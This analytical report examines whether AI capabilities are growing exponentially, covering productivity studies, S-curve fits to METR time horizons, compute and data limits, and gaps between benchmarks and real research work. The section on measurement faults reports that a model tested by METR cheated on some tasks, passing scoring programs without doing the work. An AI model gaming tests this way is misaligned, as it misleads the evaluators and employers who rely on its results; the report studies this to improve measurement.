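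Doubling pull requests need not double the software that reaches users. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, measured several stages of production for more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website for storing and sharing code. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active one from the same week a year earlier, before private use of AI was so common. Their estimates for developers who adopted all the main types of coding tool, from autocomplete to agents that work alone, shrink at every stage:

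| Stage | Output relative to no AI |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

They also found that the number of new apps in four app marketplaces has grown since mid-2025, but total use of apps in their first three months has not. The extra apps may be poor, or people may need longer to find them. The data also omit software that companies write for their own use, so they could miss some of the benefit.

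Demirer and colleagues attribute the shrinkage to stages that still need people, such as reviewing changes and managing releases. Let X be the work AI speeds up and H the human work needed afterwards, with each equal to 1 before AI. If the two have equal weight (a simplification for illustration), output is

$$Y=\left(\tfrac{1}{2}X^{-3}+\tfrac{1}{2}H^{-3}\right)^{-1/3}$$

The exponent −3 comes from their estimate of the elasticity of substitution, 0.25, which measures how easily one input can replace the other. At an elasticity of zero, neither could replace the other at all. Doubling X alone raises output by 21%, and even an unlimited X raises it by only 26%, while doubling both X and H doubles output. So the effect of better coding models depends heavily on whether AI can also speed up the human stages.

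### Profits and the wider economy

Weaker evidence on companies' returns supports the same conclusion. In December 2025, EconoFact cited studies by the MIT Media Lab and the consulting firm McKinsey suggesting that most businesses were not yet getting meaningful returns on their AI spending, though they kept investing.

Constantin reports that the AI100 panel found no effect of AI in macroeconomic data or company returns and concluded that "AI is not yet paying its way". Stanford HAI is a little more positive, finding measurable productivity gains in narrow tasks and early, mixed evidence for whole economies. AI companies' revenue has grown very quickly, but revenue measures what customers spend on AI, not what they gain from it.

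An economist in 1900 would have found equally little benefit from electric motors, which later transformed manufacturing. *AI 2027* also predicted that the largest effects would come after 2026. The missing productivity gain is therefore good evidence against claims that AI has already transformed the economy, but weak evidence that the next few years will be slow.

### Replies from those who expect fast change

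Some critics deny that adoption has been slow. Generative AI reached 53% of the population faster than personal computers or the internet did, according to The Decoder (2026). Narayanan and Kapoor reply that "deployment is not diffusion", meaning that access to a tool is weak evidence of how much people use it or what they use it for. After its fast start, ChatGPT apparently took about another year to grow from 100 million users to 200 million.

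A better reply is that AI companies can adopt AI immediately, without waiting for everyone else. There is good evidence that software companies can move quickly. At the company He and colleagues studied, AI-authored pull requests went from a small share to about 90% in the ten months after the company announced its doubling target. *Agentic Much* (2026) estimated that 22% to 29% of 128,018 GitHub projects were using coding agents by February 2026, about a year after such agents emerged. But even the company He and colleagues studied, which paid for unlimited use of AI tools, needed ten months to reach its target.

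Scott Alexander, a co-author of *AI 2027*, puts more weight on AI that improves itself. An AI company could automate its research without any change in hospitals or law firms, and METR's estimate that Anthropic's progress has doubled in speed gives this some support. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that improving an AI system's design cannot remove obstacles outside it, though they concede in a footnote that they are more likely to be wrong if AI becomes able to improve itself. Faster research would shorten only the invention stage, so AI would also have to shorten the later stages for society to change quickly.

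AI might shorten the delay by taking over the human work that causes it. A study by He and colleagues provides the most direct evidence. As pull requests multiplied, the share that AI tools reviewed rose from about 19% to 84%, while the share that people reviewed fell from 89% to 68%. Developers did not later reverse a larger share of changes, so AI seems to have relieved part of the bottleneck without an obvious loss of quality. However, the remaining reviewers each handled twice as many pull requests and commented on a smaller proportion of them, so some careful checking may have stopped. Many faults also never lead to a reversal. Code review is an easy case, because a company can change it without asking a regulator or rebuilding anything. There is no comparable evidence yet for obstacles such as drug trials or licensing laws.

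The blogger oliviahelens makes a different objection in *AI is Not Normal Technology*, arguing that slow effects at first do not show that AI belongs in the same class as earlier technologies. She still thinks Narayanan and Kapoor are probably closer to right than wrong about the labour market in 2035.

### Predictions specific to this view

If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, capability scores could keep rising for many years while employment and output per worker change gradually, at different times in different industries. Those who expect transformation within a few years think the economic effects will soon follow the scores, while those who expect a stall think the scores will level off. A sudden rise in output across many industries would be strong evidence against Narayanan and Kapoor's view. A stall would leave their main claim untested, because it could also explain slow effects.

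Their view also implies that a firm's gains depend heavily on how long it has used AI and how much it has reorganised. He and colleagues found larger gains with longer use, but could not separate the effect of longer use from that of better models released during the same months.

The essay also predicts, more narrowly, that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people, especially teams with simple software, at forecasting events such as elections or at persuading people to act against their own interests. Narayanan and Kapoor think skilled people are already close to the limit that chance sets on such tasks. They do not consider persuading someone to give to charity a good test, since people often do that willingly. They admit it is unclear how much to allow for minor human weaknesses such as impatience, so a narrow win for AI would be hard to interpret.

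Finally, they expect a growing share of human work to consist of telling AI systems what to do and checking the results. Code review is an early test of this. So far, AI has created more checking to do and has also taken over much of it.

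## Whether the growth curve is bending

The forecasts of rapid change and of slow adoption both assume that AI capabilities will keep improving at about the present pace. Neither METR's time horizons nor Epoch AI's index has shown a lasting slowdown since GPT-4. But a trend can look almost the same whether or not it is about to slow, so it also matters whether developers will soon run short of computing power or data.

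### Why a slowdown is hard to see early

Exponential growth has a constant doubling time. Logistic growth follows an S-shaped curve, which starts out like an exponential and then levels off at a ceiling. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) describes it as exponential growth minus a small quadratic term. If y is the present level, K the ceiling and r the growth rate far below the ceiling, then

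$$\frac{dy}{dt}=ry-\frac{ry^2}{K}=ry\left(1-\frac{y}{K}\right)$$

As y approaches the ceiling K, the doubling time lengthens by a factor of 1/(1 − y/K). It is only 5% longer when y is a twentieth of K, 25% longer at a fifth, and twice as long at half.

Suppose time horizons are heading for a ceiling of 320 hours, the best model is at 16 hours, and the doubling time far below the ceiling is four months. The two curves then give these horizons:

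| Months from now | Exponential | Logistic |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 16 hours | 16 hours |
| 4 | 32 hours | 30 hours |
| 8 | 64 hours | 56 hours |
| 12 | 128 hours | 95 hours |
| 17 | 304 hours | 160 hours |

If the doubling time lengthened from four months to five, the gap between the old and new trends would take 17 months to reach a factor of about two, which is METR's usual margin of error for a single model. Measuring many models reduces that error, but the underlying doubling time is also uncertain. Published estimates range from three to seven months, so a slowdown of this size would be easy to miss.

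The forum post *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* fitted four curves to METR's results up to GPT-5.2, including an ordinary exponential, an accelerating curve and one with a ceiling. All four fitted about equally well, but their forecasts differed greatly. The accelerating curve reached a one-month horizon about ten months before the exponential did, and the curve with a ceiling almost never reached it. The fourth curve could bend either way, and the data favoured an upward bend, which is weak evidence against a slowdown.

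The shape of the curve also depends on the measure. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) notes that exponential growth in effective compute could produce linear growth in capabilities, exponential growth or anything in between. The straight line on Epoch AI's index corresponds to a constant doubling time for METR's horizons, so it is not a sign of slowing. Growth in those horizons could also have seemed to slow once models passed the easy stretch that Nguyen and Fithian found between two and 30 minutes, but it stayed fast.

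### A forecast of a plateau

In February 2026, Ge, Bastani and Bastani of the University of Pennsylvania argued in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* that the curve was already bending. They disputed METR's claim that a logistic curve fitted to its data would bend only far in the future. They fitted an S-curve to METR's time horizons for 15 leading models, from GPT-2 in February 2019 to GPT-5.1 Codex Max in November 2025. The curve's midpoint was 6 June 2025, which would mean that horizons were already more than halfway to their ceiling when the paper was published.

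They also proposed a model with two sources of progress:

$$h=\gamma_1\,B(t)\,\bigl[1+\gamma_2\,R(t)\bigr]$$

Here h is the time horizon and B is the ability of the base model, before developers train it to reason. R is the contribution of reasoning, which is zero for models not trained to reason. B and R each follow an S-curve over time, and the two γ values set their scale. Because the terms multiply, fast improvement in reasoning can hide a levelling-off in base models.

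The fitted midpoints were 21 November 2024 for base models and 6 June 2026 for reasoning. The combined forecast stayed close to METR's exponential until about 3 July 2026 and then levelled off. Ge and colleagues thought a breakthrough as large as reasoning could prevent the plateau.

Their single S-curve fitted the 15 horizons much better than METR's exponential did, with a mean squared error of 27 against 340. The errors seem to be in minutes, which would make the typical miss about 5 minutes for the S-curve and 18 for the exponential. But squaring errors in minutes gives the newest models nearly all the weight. A 10% error is 14 minutes for GPT-5 and less than half a minute for GPT-4, so once squared, GPT-5's error counts over 1,000 times as much. METR fits the logarithms of the horizons, which gives equal percentage errors equal weight. The choice of scale probably explains much of the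 disagreement about when the curve bends.

The evidence for the model with two sources is weaker. Its error was 204, lower than METR's, but it has six adjustable numbers where METR's trend has two, and 15 AI models are very few for fitting six. When Ge and colleagues replaced its S-curves with exponentials, the error rose to 2,875, more than eight times that of METR's simple exponential. This should not happen if both are fitted the same way, because the more complicated formula can reproduce the simple one. The difference must come from the fitting methods, since Ge and colleagues fitted their formula to successes and failures on individual tasks and METR fitted its trend to the horizons.

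They acknowledged that this made the comparison unfair, and that they had tested every curve on the data used to fit it. They said they aimed to offer a plausible alternative to exponential growth, not a rigorous forecast. A later version for the machine-learning conference ICML repeats that aim, but its title makes a stronger claim: *Position: AI Capabilities Are Not Increasing Exponentially*.

### How the forecast has fared

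The single S-curve implies a low ceiling, below about 5.2 hours. Its mean squared error is 27 over 15 models, so it is within about 20 minutes of each model's measured horizon. GPT-5's measured horizon was 137 minutes, so the curve is below 157 minutes in August 2025. It reached its midpoint two months earlier, at a lower value, and its ceiling is twice that value.

Later models have exceeded that ceiling, even after it is adjusted for METR's enlarged set of tasks. METR (2026) found that GPT-5's horizon was 55% longer on the enlarged set, and raising the ceiling by the same proportion gives 8.1 hours. Claude Opus 4.6 had an estimated horizon of 12 hours in February 2026, although its confidence interval started at 5.3. Claude Mythos Preview reached at least 16 hours in March, and even the lower end of its interval, 8.5 hours, is above the adjusted ceiling. Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids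 Won't Save You* puts the paper first in a mock hall of fame for S-curves that forecasters announced too early. Second place goes to repeated forecasts that the growth of solar power would level off.

The two-source model is harder to test because its forecast diverged from METR's exponential only in July 2026, and both forecasts were already too low by then. If GPT-5's 214 minutes on the enlarged set had doubled every seven months, the horizon would have reached 10.5 hours in July, but Mythos Preview's estimate had exceeded that four months earlier.

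The evidence since July shows no plateau. GPT-6 Astra kept Epoch AI's index on its recent trend in September, and in November Kinniment and colleagues found that the capabilities relevant to AI research were still improving rapidly, though they were getting harder to measure. These results refute the low ceiling but leave a higher one possible, and five months is too short to rule out a gradual slowdown.

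### If computing power grows more slowly

A forecast of a slowdown is more convincing when it identifies a cause. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, asked what would happen if companies could no longer increase their computing power so quickly. They assumed that the time horizon depends on effective compute. The growth rate of the horizon is then

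$$g_Y=\varepsilon\,(g_C+g_A)$$

where the growth rates on the right are those of training compute and algorithmic efficiency, and ε is the percentage by which the horizon grows when effective compute rises by 1%.

They also assumed that algorithms improve only through experiments, which need compute of their own, and that new ideas may get harder to find. The growth of algorithmic efficiency then settles at a fixed multiple, m, of the growth of experimental compute. If companies expand training and experiments at the same rate g, the equation becomes

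$$g_Y=\varepsilon\,(1+m)\,g$$

From 2019 to 2025, horizons and compute both grew at steady rates, so ε must have been constant over that period. If it stays constant, halving the growth rate of compute halves the growth rate of horizons, because companies can increase both training and experiments only half as fast.

To test whether ε is constant, the researchers compared models of different sizes within two families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. Models within a family use the same algorithms, so differences in their horizons come mostly from compute. They estimated ε at about 0.45, which means that ten times as much training compute makes the horizon 2.8 times as long. The relationship was roughly constant but weakened a little for the largest models. The evidence is limited, because it covers only two families and the researchers had to infer most of the horizons from other benchmarks.

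The forecast uses OpenAI's projections of its own spending on compute, reported in the press in September 2025. In those projections, compute grows at close to its earlier rate until about 2028 and more slowly afterwards. A one-month horizon at a 50% success rate would then arrive in 2033 instead of 2029. At an 80% success rate, it would arrive seven years later than the trend suggests.

The delay is longer at 80% because models are further from the goal when the slowdown begins. If the horizon doubles every seven months before the slowdown and every 21 months after it, each remaining doubling takes 14 months longer. A goal two doublings away is then reached 28 months late, and one five doublings away is reached 70 months late.

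Time horizons have since grown faster than the seven-month doubling trend these forecasts started from. If growth continues from Mythos Preview's 16-hour horizon, models would reach a one-month horizon at a 50% success rate between spring 2027 and early 2028, before or around the start of the projected slowdown. Models are further from a one-month horizon at an 80% success rate, so the slowdown could still delay that milestone substantially if horizons doubled every seven months.

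The forecast also excludes a software-only acceleration, in which AI systems improve algorithms fast enough to speed up progress without more computing power. Whitfill and colleagues treat compute as the only limit on research, so in their model extra researchers, human or artificial, make no difference. If AI researchers could find better algorithms with the same compute, the delay would be shorter and might disappear. When human researchers are added to the model, halving the growth of compute still reduces the growth of horizons by about 45%, instead of 50%. But this assumes that staff numbers keep growing by 60% a year, and a company could multiply AI researchers much faster.

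Recent evidence suggests that progress is not strictly proportional to compute. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR is confident that faster growth in compute did not cause Anthropic's recent acceleration. But diminishing returns could make the forecast too optimistic. When Whitfill and colleagues allowed ε to fall as compute grew, the delay in reaching a one-week horizon increased from two years to seven.

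Better algorithms would probably still produce some progress if training compute stopped growing. Ho and colleagues estimated that better algorithms would raise capability by about 0.3 units a year, with a wide range of 0.1 to 0.5, compared with 0.55 for the best models overall. These units are from an early version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, and each equals about 23 of today's points. Ho and colleagues measured the algorithmic rate while companies were rapidly expanding their experiments, so it might not last if experimental compute stopped growing too.

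### The physical limits on training

In *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* (2024), Sevilla, Besiroglu and colleagues at Epoch AI examined four possible limits on training compute. They concluded that companies could probably train a model with 2 × 10²⁹ operations by 2030, about 10,000 times as many as GPT-4 used. That would require compute to keep growing about fourfold a year.

If training compute has grown that fast since GPT-4, the largest training run in late 2026 would use about 3 × 10²⁷ operations. The last column of the table compares this extrapolation with the lower estimate for each limit.

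| Input | Largest run possible by 2030 | Share of the lower estimate reached by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Electric power at one site | 10²⁸ to 3 × 10²⁹ | About a third |
| Chips and memory | 10²⁹ to 5 × 10³⁰ | 3% |
| Data | 6 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³² | 6% |
| Training time | 3 × 10³⁰ to 10³² | 0.1% |

These limits are for 2030, and supplies in 2026 are smaller, so the real shares are higher for power and chips.

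Electric power is the tightest limit. Sevilla and colleagues expected the largest sites to have between one and five gigawatts by 2030. At fourfold growth, a training run would reach the lower estimate in late 2027, shortly before the slowdown in OpenAI's spending projections. Companies can spread a run over several sites if the connections between them are fast enough, which would raise the limit to between 2 × 10²⁸ and 2 × 10³⁰ operations. They can also build power stations, but that takes years of planning.

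The main bottlenecks for chips in 2024 were high-bandwidth memory, which supplies a processor with data quickly, and the advanced packaging that joins it to the processor. Sevilla and colleagues expected manufacturers to make enough chips by 2030 for a single training run to use the equivalent of 100 million H100s, Nvidia's leading AI chip at the time, with a range of 20 million to 400 million. Companies also need chips to serve their users, and models that do more computation before answering increase that demand.

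The data limit is the most uncertain. Sevilla and colleagues estimated that the indexed web held about 500 trillion words and that images, video and audio might triple the supply of training data. Their total depends heavily on how much of this material is good enough to use. In November 2026, the AI100 panel found that new high-quality data is running short, which suggests that the lower estimates were more realistic. Reinforcement learning reduces the need for new text, but it requires tasks whose results a program or person can score.

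Training time is a limit because some calculations have to wait for others. The model's parameters have to be updated after each batch of text before the next batch can begin. More chips allow larger batches, but these add little beyond a certain size. Larger models also have more layers, which have to run in sequence. At fourfold growth, this limit would not matter until late 2031 at the earliest.

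Infobae reports that METR's recent assessment of Anthropic saw no evidence of major obstacles to progress in compute, data or algorithms over the following 12 months. METR was not confident in this conclusion and had changed its mind several times during the work. Outsiders cannot check it properly because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR considered most informative.

### The plateau reports of 2024 and 2025

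People have twice reported a plateau since GPT-4, and the indices allow a check on both reports. The scores below come from Ho and colleagues:

| Model | Release | Trained to reason | Capability score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | No | 1.60 |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | No | 1.77 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (updated) | October 2024 | No | 1.97 |
| o1 | December 2024 | Yes | 2.28 |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | No | 2.09 |
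| o3 | April 2025 | Yes | 2.51 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | Yes | 2.65 |

*OpenAI Shifts Strategy as Rate of 'GPT' AI Improvements Slows* (The Information, November 2024) reported that OpenAI's next model, code-named Orion, improved on GPT-4 much less than GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3. Some OpenAI researchers doubted that Orion was reliably better at tasks such as coding. OpenAI released Orion in February 2025 as GPT-4.5.

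The scores support the disappointment with Orion. GPT-4.5 scored only 0.12 units higher than a Claude model released four months earlier, and lower than OpenAI's own o1. But o1, released in December 2024, scored 0.31 units higher than the same Claude model, so AI as a whole had not plateaued. Ho and colleagues calculated that a straight line through the best scores up to September 2024 would have slightly underestimated the next year's progress. Every model that set a new record after October 2024 was a reasoning model.

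The launch of GPT-5 in August 2025 revived the doubts. In *Experts Concerned That AI Progress Could Be Speeding Toward a Sudden Wall*, Landymore describes GPT-5's benchmark gains as marginal and says many users found it worse to talk to. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of neural networks, thought AI might hit an unforeseen difficulty with no quick solution, though he considered this unlikely.

GPT-5 scored only 0.14 units higher than o3, but o3 was less than four months old. The annual rate was therefore 0.45 units, slightly below the average of 0.55 but within the margin of error. GPT-5 also scored 0.56 units higher than GPT-4.5, which was less than six months old. Frequent releases made each improvement look small next to the jump from GPT-3 to GPT-4, which took nearly three years.

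Google's Gemini 3 models restored some confidence in November 2025, according to Landymore. The same month, Claude Opus 4.5 reached a time horizon of 320 minutes, one and a half times GPT-5's on the same tasks. By September 2026 the best score on Epoch AI's index was 17 points above GPT-5's. This gain is equivalent to about 0.7 units in 13 months, slightly faster than the average rate before GPT-5.

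### One S-curve after another

Reasoning models succeeded just as GPT-4.5 disappointed people, which suggests that AI progress may be a series of S-curves. Each method improves quickly and then levels off, but a newer method keeps overall progress going. On this view, the Orion report described a real slowdown in pretraining, but reinforcement learning and longer thinking more than made up for it.

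The scores of models without reasoning only partly fit this account. These models were improving faster when reasoning models arrived, with scores rising by 0.17 units in the 14 months from GPT-4 to GPT-4o and by 0.32 in the next nine months. They were falling behind reasoning models but had not clearly levelled off, although Ge and colleagues' midpoint of November 2024 implies that they should have. Reasoning also cannot explain when the overall acceleration began, since Ho and colleagues date it to April 2024, five months before OpenAI released its first reasoning model. However, their method often finds false accelerations in simulated data.

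Ge and colleagues also derived how growth changes when several S-curves multiply together. With three equal technologies that level off at different times, growth starts at three times the rate of a single technology, falls to twice that rate when the first levels off, then to the single rate, and stops after the last. The doubling time for a fixed set of such technologies therefore lengthens. METR's doubling time instead shortened from about seven months to about four, so new methods must have arrived or existing ones improved faster than before.

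Past replacements don't guarantee another one. Astral Codex Ten cites the airspeed record, which rose through three or four generations of aircraft technology, including propellers and turbojets, then stopped at about 3,500 km/h because going faster was not worth the cost or the regulatory trouble. AI companies have much stronger reasons to look for a successor to reasoning, since Morgan Stanley projects that expanding AI data centres will cost $2.9 trillion by 2028. More spending allows more attempts at a new method but doesn't ensure that one will succeed before reasoning levels off.

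## Whether benchmark trends describe real work

METR's time horizons and Epoch AI's index (the ECI) both come from tests, and a model can do well on tests without being equally useful at work. Ramez Naam, a futurist and science fiction author, argued in *The Real World vs the Graphs* in November 2026 that the difference is enormous. He used figures from Google and OpenAI on how AI performs when their own staff give it research tasks. At Google, AI succeeded 80% of the time on tasks that take a person about nine minutes. The equivalent task length at OpenAI was 16 minutes, by his adjusted figure. He then used ECI scores to extrapolate METR's chart, which gave about six hours for Google and nine hours for OpenAI, or 41 and 33 times as long.

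Naam also thinks the gap is growing, which matters more for forecasting than its current size. A constant gap would push back the dates predicted from benchmarks by a fixed number of months, while a growing one would mean that AI is improving more slowly at real work than on tests.

### The companies' own figures

OpenAI's figures come from the requests its researchers make to coding agents in their daily work. In its September post, OpenAI used an AI agent to judge whether each task had succeeded, and left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain. This probably makes the agents look better, because success is hardest to establish in open-ended work. OpenAI also grouped the tasks by estimates of how long a person would need, which are less reliable than the times METR got by timing people.

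In the September data, researchers also had to intervene at least once in over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks. OpenAI's November update instead gives rates for tasks that agents completed on their own. OpenAI estimates that from March to October, this rate rose from 23% to 46% for two-to-four-hour tasks and from 13% to 35% for four-to-eight-hour tasks.

Google published a similar chart when it released its Gemini 4 Argon model, but the chart covers only one period, so it cannot show whether the gap is growing. Two findings in Google's safety report for that release, *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), fit Naam's view. Google found no significant acceleration of AI research as a whole, and found that people were still involved in the parts that AI was beginning to automate.

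Naam raised the success rates behind OpenAI's figure because researchers sometimes give agents ambiguous or impossible tasks, and the software tools agents rely on sometimes fail. He describes only the OpenAI figure as adjusted, so 16 minutes and nine minutes are not a fair comparison of the two companies' models.

Allowing for impossible tasks has a large effect on an 80% horizon. If one task in ten is impossible, an agent has to succeed on 89% of the others to reach 80%. If more than one in five is impossible, no agent can reach 80% at any task length. A 50% horizon is less sensitive, since with one impossible task in ten an agent needs to succeed on 56% of the others.

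### A constant gap or a growing one

A factor of 33 is about five doublings. If real and benchmark horizons both double every four months, real horizons stay about 20 months behind. If real horizons double only every eight months while benchmark horizons still double every four, the factor of 33 also doubles every eight months. The table shows how long it would take in each case to reach a one-month horizon (167 working hours) at 80% success, starting from October 2026.

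| Case | Horizon in October 2026 | Doubling time | Months to 167 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark extrapolation | 8.8 hours | 4 months | 17 |
| Real work, constant gap | 16 minutes | 4 months | 37 |
| Real work, growing gap | 16 minutes | 8 months | 74 |

Naam's evidence for a growing gap is that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew far more slowly from June to October than the forecasts implied. But success rates on longer tasks suggest faster progress. In October, agents succeeded on 35% of four-to-eight-hour tasks, compared with 23% of tasks half as long in March. At that level of success, the length of task they could handle more than doubled in seven months.

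METR's formula allows a rough estimate at other success rates. The middle of the two-to-four-hour group is about 2.8 hours on a logarithmic scale, and the middle of the four-to-eight-hour group is 5.7 hours. Drawing METR's curve through the two success rates for each month gives these horizons:

| Success rate | March 2026 | October 2026 | Implied doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours | 5 months |
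| 80% | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 19 months |

Each curve is based on only two rates, and the 80% values lie far below the range of lengths those rates cover. The match with Naam's 16 minutes is partly luck, since his figure includes an adjustment. Despite these limitations, the difference between the two rows is too large to ignore.

For comparison, the Russian article *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) reports that OpenAI's models have gained 16.4 points a year since August 2025 on the company's internal version of the ECI. Epoch AI's figure for the leading models is 14 points a year. At five points per doubling, these rates give doubling times of 3.7 and 4.3 months. OpenAI's 50% horizon on real work has therefore grown almost as fast as the benchmarks suggest, while its 80% horizon has grown much more slowly. Naam's claim of a widening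 gap holds at the 80% success rate he chose, but the gap mostly disappears at 50%.

The gap is also smaller at a 50% success rate. Astra's ECI score implies a horizon of 24 to 38 hours on METR's tasks, which is 11 to 17 times OpenAI's 2.2 hours.

Growth at 80% may be slow partly because success now depends more on the kind of work than on its length. OpenAI's agents succeeded on 79% of requests to monitor a training run and 72% of technical questions, but on only 35% of requests to launch a training run, 29% of requests to build environments for training and testing models, and 25% of requests to write code for running models efficiently. According to TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*, success rates for broader categories between August and October ranged from 43% for research infrastructure to 69% for communication.

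Averaging such different kinds of work can make an 80% horizon misleading. Suppose tasks of every length are split evenly between two kinds, and agents complete 79% of one kind and 25% of the other. Overall success is then 52% at every length, so there is no 80% horizon, even though agents do half the work quite reliably. Improvement on the harder kind could raise the average a lot without creating an 80% horizon. A separate horizon for each kind of work would be more useful to a company deciding what to automate.

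### What researchers choose to delegate

The companies' success rates also depend on which tasks people give to AI. OpenAI observed in September that its researchers were delegating longer and higher-level tasks than before. Grouping tasks by length corrects for part of this change, but the tasks within a group can still become harder.

Suppose an agent succeeds on 90% of routine tasks and 30% of difficult ones, and researchers give it equal numbers of each. Its overall success rate is 60%. Its successor succeeds on 95% of routine tasks and 45% of difficult ones, but researchers trust it more and give it four difficult tasks for every routine one. The overall rate falls to 55%, although the new agent is better at both kinds of task.

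Success rates can also rise without any improvement in the model if researchers learn what agents do well and stop giving them hopeless tasks. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas de investigación sin ayuda humana* (2026) reports OpenAI's warning that changes in what researchers delegate may explain part of the increase since March.

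Use of agents grew so quickly during the months Naam examined that the mix of tasks in October was probably very different from the mix in June. Counting eight hours of running time as a working day, agents did about half a working day of work per researcher each day in May and 5.7 working days by October. The median researcher's daily use of agents, priced at OpenAI's public rates, rose from just over $600 in mid-August to $2,400 in October. Harder tasks could account for some of the slow growth at 80%, but OpenAI's figures are not enough to determine how much, or whether the overall bias runs the other way.

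### Why METR's tasks differ from work

METR's timing method accounts for part of the gap, because METR timed newcomers, and an expert who knows the field can be as much as ten times faster, according to Naam. If OpenAI's estimates assume an experienced insider, this difference alone could reduce a 33-fold gap to about threefold and nearly close the gap at 50%. The difference would be fairly constant, so it would make the forecast dates later without changing the growth rate.

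Other differences could widen the gap. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* quotes several that METR's researchers acknowledged. A program scores every task, which rules out much open-ended work that calls for judgement. The models do not have to cooperate or compete with anyone, they rarely have to conserve a limited resource, and few tasks penalise mistakes heavily. Lee's *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (2026) adds that people at work may not know what needs doing, may change the goal halfway through, and may disagree afterwards about whether the result is good.

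These complications are rare in ten-minute tasks but hard to avoid in month-long ones. An agent fixing a single error in a program may need only the code. An agent redesigning the program also has to find out what the users want and agree on changes with other teams. Benchmark horizons could therefore become a worse guide to real work as they lengthen, even if they were accurate for short tasks.

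Automatic scoring also accepts some work that people would reject. According to the title of a note linked in METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026), many code changes that pass SWE-bench's tests would not be merged into the projects' main code. A change can pass every test and still be badly organised or hard to maintain.

Witkin concludes that METR's chart provides almost no evidence about whether AI will soon replace much human knowledge work. He also objects that METR timed a very small and unrepresentative group of people. This objection is less damaging to the trend, since the doubling time barely changed in ErnestScribbler's reanalysis. A reliable trend on self-contained tasks could still be a poor guide to other work, but OpenAI's 50% figures are some evidence against this, at least for tasks lasting a few hours.

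### Faults in measuring the trend

METR's choice of tasks affects the measured growth rate too. When it enlarged its task set in January 2026, the estimated doubling time since 2024 fell from 109 days to 89, which raises the growth in time horizons from about tenfold a year to 17-fold. METR thinks the new tasks probably follow a slightly different distribution of difficulty, because it had no rigid criteria for selecting them. The change is within the margin of error, but it came from switching between two sets of tasks that largely overlap.

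For the strongest models, the main problem is that there are too few long tasks. Only five of METR's 228 tasks took people 16 hours or more, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*. Lee points out that with so few long tasks, it is unclear whether the acceleration of early 2026 was real or a statistical accident.

This shortage affects an 80% horizon less. Marcus wrote in May, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, that METR's tasks still left plenty of room to measure models at 80% success or higher, even though Claude Mythos Preview had nearly exhausted them at 50%. At 80%, the best horizons were a few hours, a range in which METR has many more tasks. However, faulty tasks are a bigger problem at high success rates, for the same reason that impossible requests are in OpenAI's data.

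Cheating can make an estimate almost meaningless. In June 2026 METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and found that it cheated on some tasks. The model's horizon depends on how METR counts those attempts:

| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|
| Count it as failure | about 11.3 hours |
| Exclude those attempts | about 71 hours |
| Count it as success | more than 270 hours |

METR considered none of these figures robust. The highest is at least 24 times the lowest, which is 4.6 doublings, or about 18 months of progress at four months per doubling. So the rule for counting cheating can change the figure by nearly as much as the gap that Naam found.

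Counting cheating as failure is closest to what an employer would care about, since an answer that passes the scoring program without doing the task is useless. It may still understate the model's ability, because the model might have solved some of those tasks without cheating. Excluding the attempts overstates it if models cheat mostly on tasks they cannot otherwise solve, because the remaining tasks are easier than the full set. Cheating should be less of a problem in OpenAI's figures if researchers notice when an answer doesn't work, but the company's automatic judge could also miss it.

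### METR's trial of experienced developers

The best-known evidence that benchmark results do not carry over to work is a randomised trial that METR ran in early 2025. Sixteen experienced developers supplied 246 real tasks from open-source software projects they knew well, and METR decided at random whether they could use AI on each one. The developers took 19% longer on tasks when they could use AI. Afterwards they still believed that AI had made them about 20% faster.

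Because chance decided which tasks involved AI, the trial avoids the delegation problem in OpenAI's data. It also measured how much AI helped a person, so it would count any time a model saved on parts of a task, even if the model failed at the whole task. But the sample was narrow, with 16 people working on familiar projects. The result is also out of date, because the leading models' time horizons on METR's tasks rose from about an hour at the time to at least 16 hours a year later.

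METR began a larger follow-up later in 2025, but developers had become so used to AI that some refused to take part if they might have to work without it, and others held back the tasks for which they most wanted it. The results suggested a speed-up, which METR thought was probably an underestimate because the missing developers and tasks were those that stood to gain most. METR therefore decided to redesign the experiment.

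The developers' mistaken belief is a reason to be careful with opinion surveys. Infobae reports that 27 of 28 OpenAI researchers would rather work with the company's latest internal model than with a mid-career human engineer plus a model from 2024. That preference is weak evidence about how much faster they work with the new model.

### A measurement that would settle the dispute

METR has started to make its tests more like real work, as Naam acknowledges. In the November update, its own staff judged some of the results, which overcomes some of the limits of automatic scoring. But the tasks still come from METR and may not match the mix of work at an AI company.

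A better test would start with a random sample of everything a company's researchers had to do over some period, including the work they kept for themselves. The company would save the code and documents as they were when each task began. Insiders and newcomers would both do some of the tasks under timed conditions, which would directly measure the effect of experience. People who needed the results would then judge each attempt without knowing whether a person or a model had made it.

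The company could run its older models on the same tasks. OpenAI, for example, could test models from GPT-5 to GPT-6.2 Astra and measure 15 months of progress at once. Because every model would get the same tasks, changes in what people chose to delegate would not affect the comparison. OpenAI would have to check that the newer models had not been trained on the finished work.

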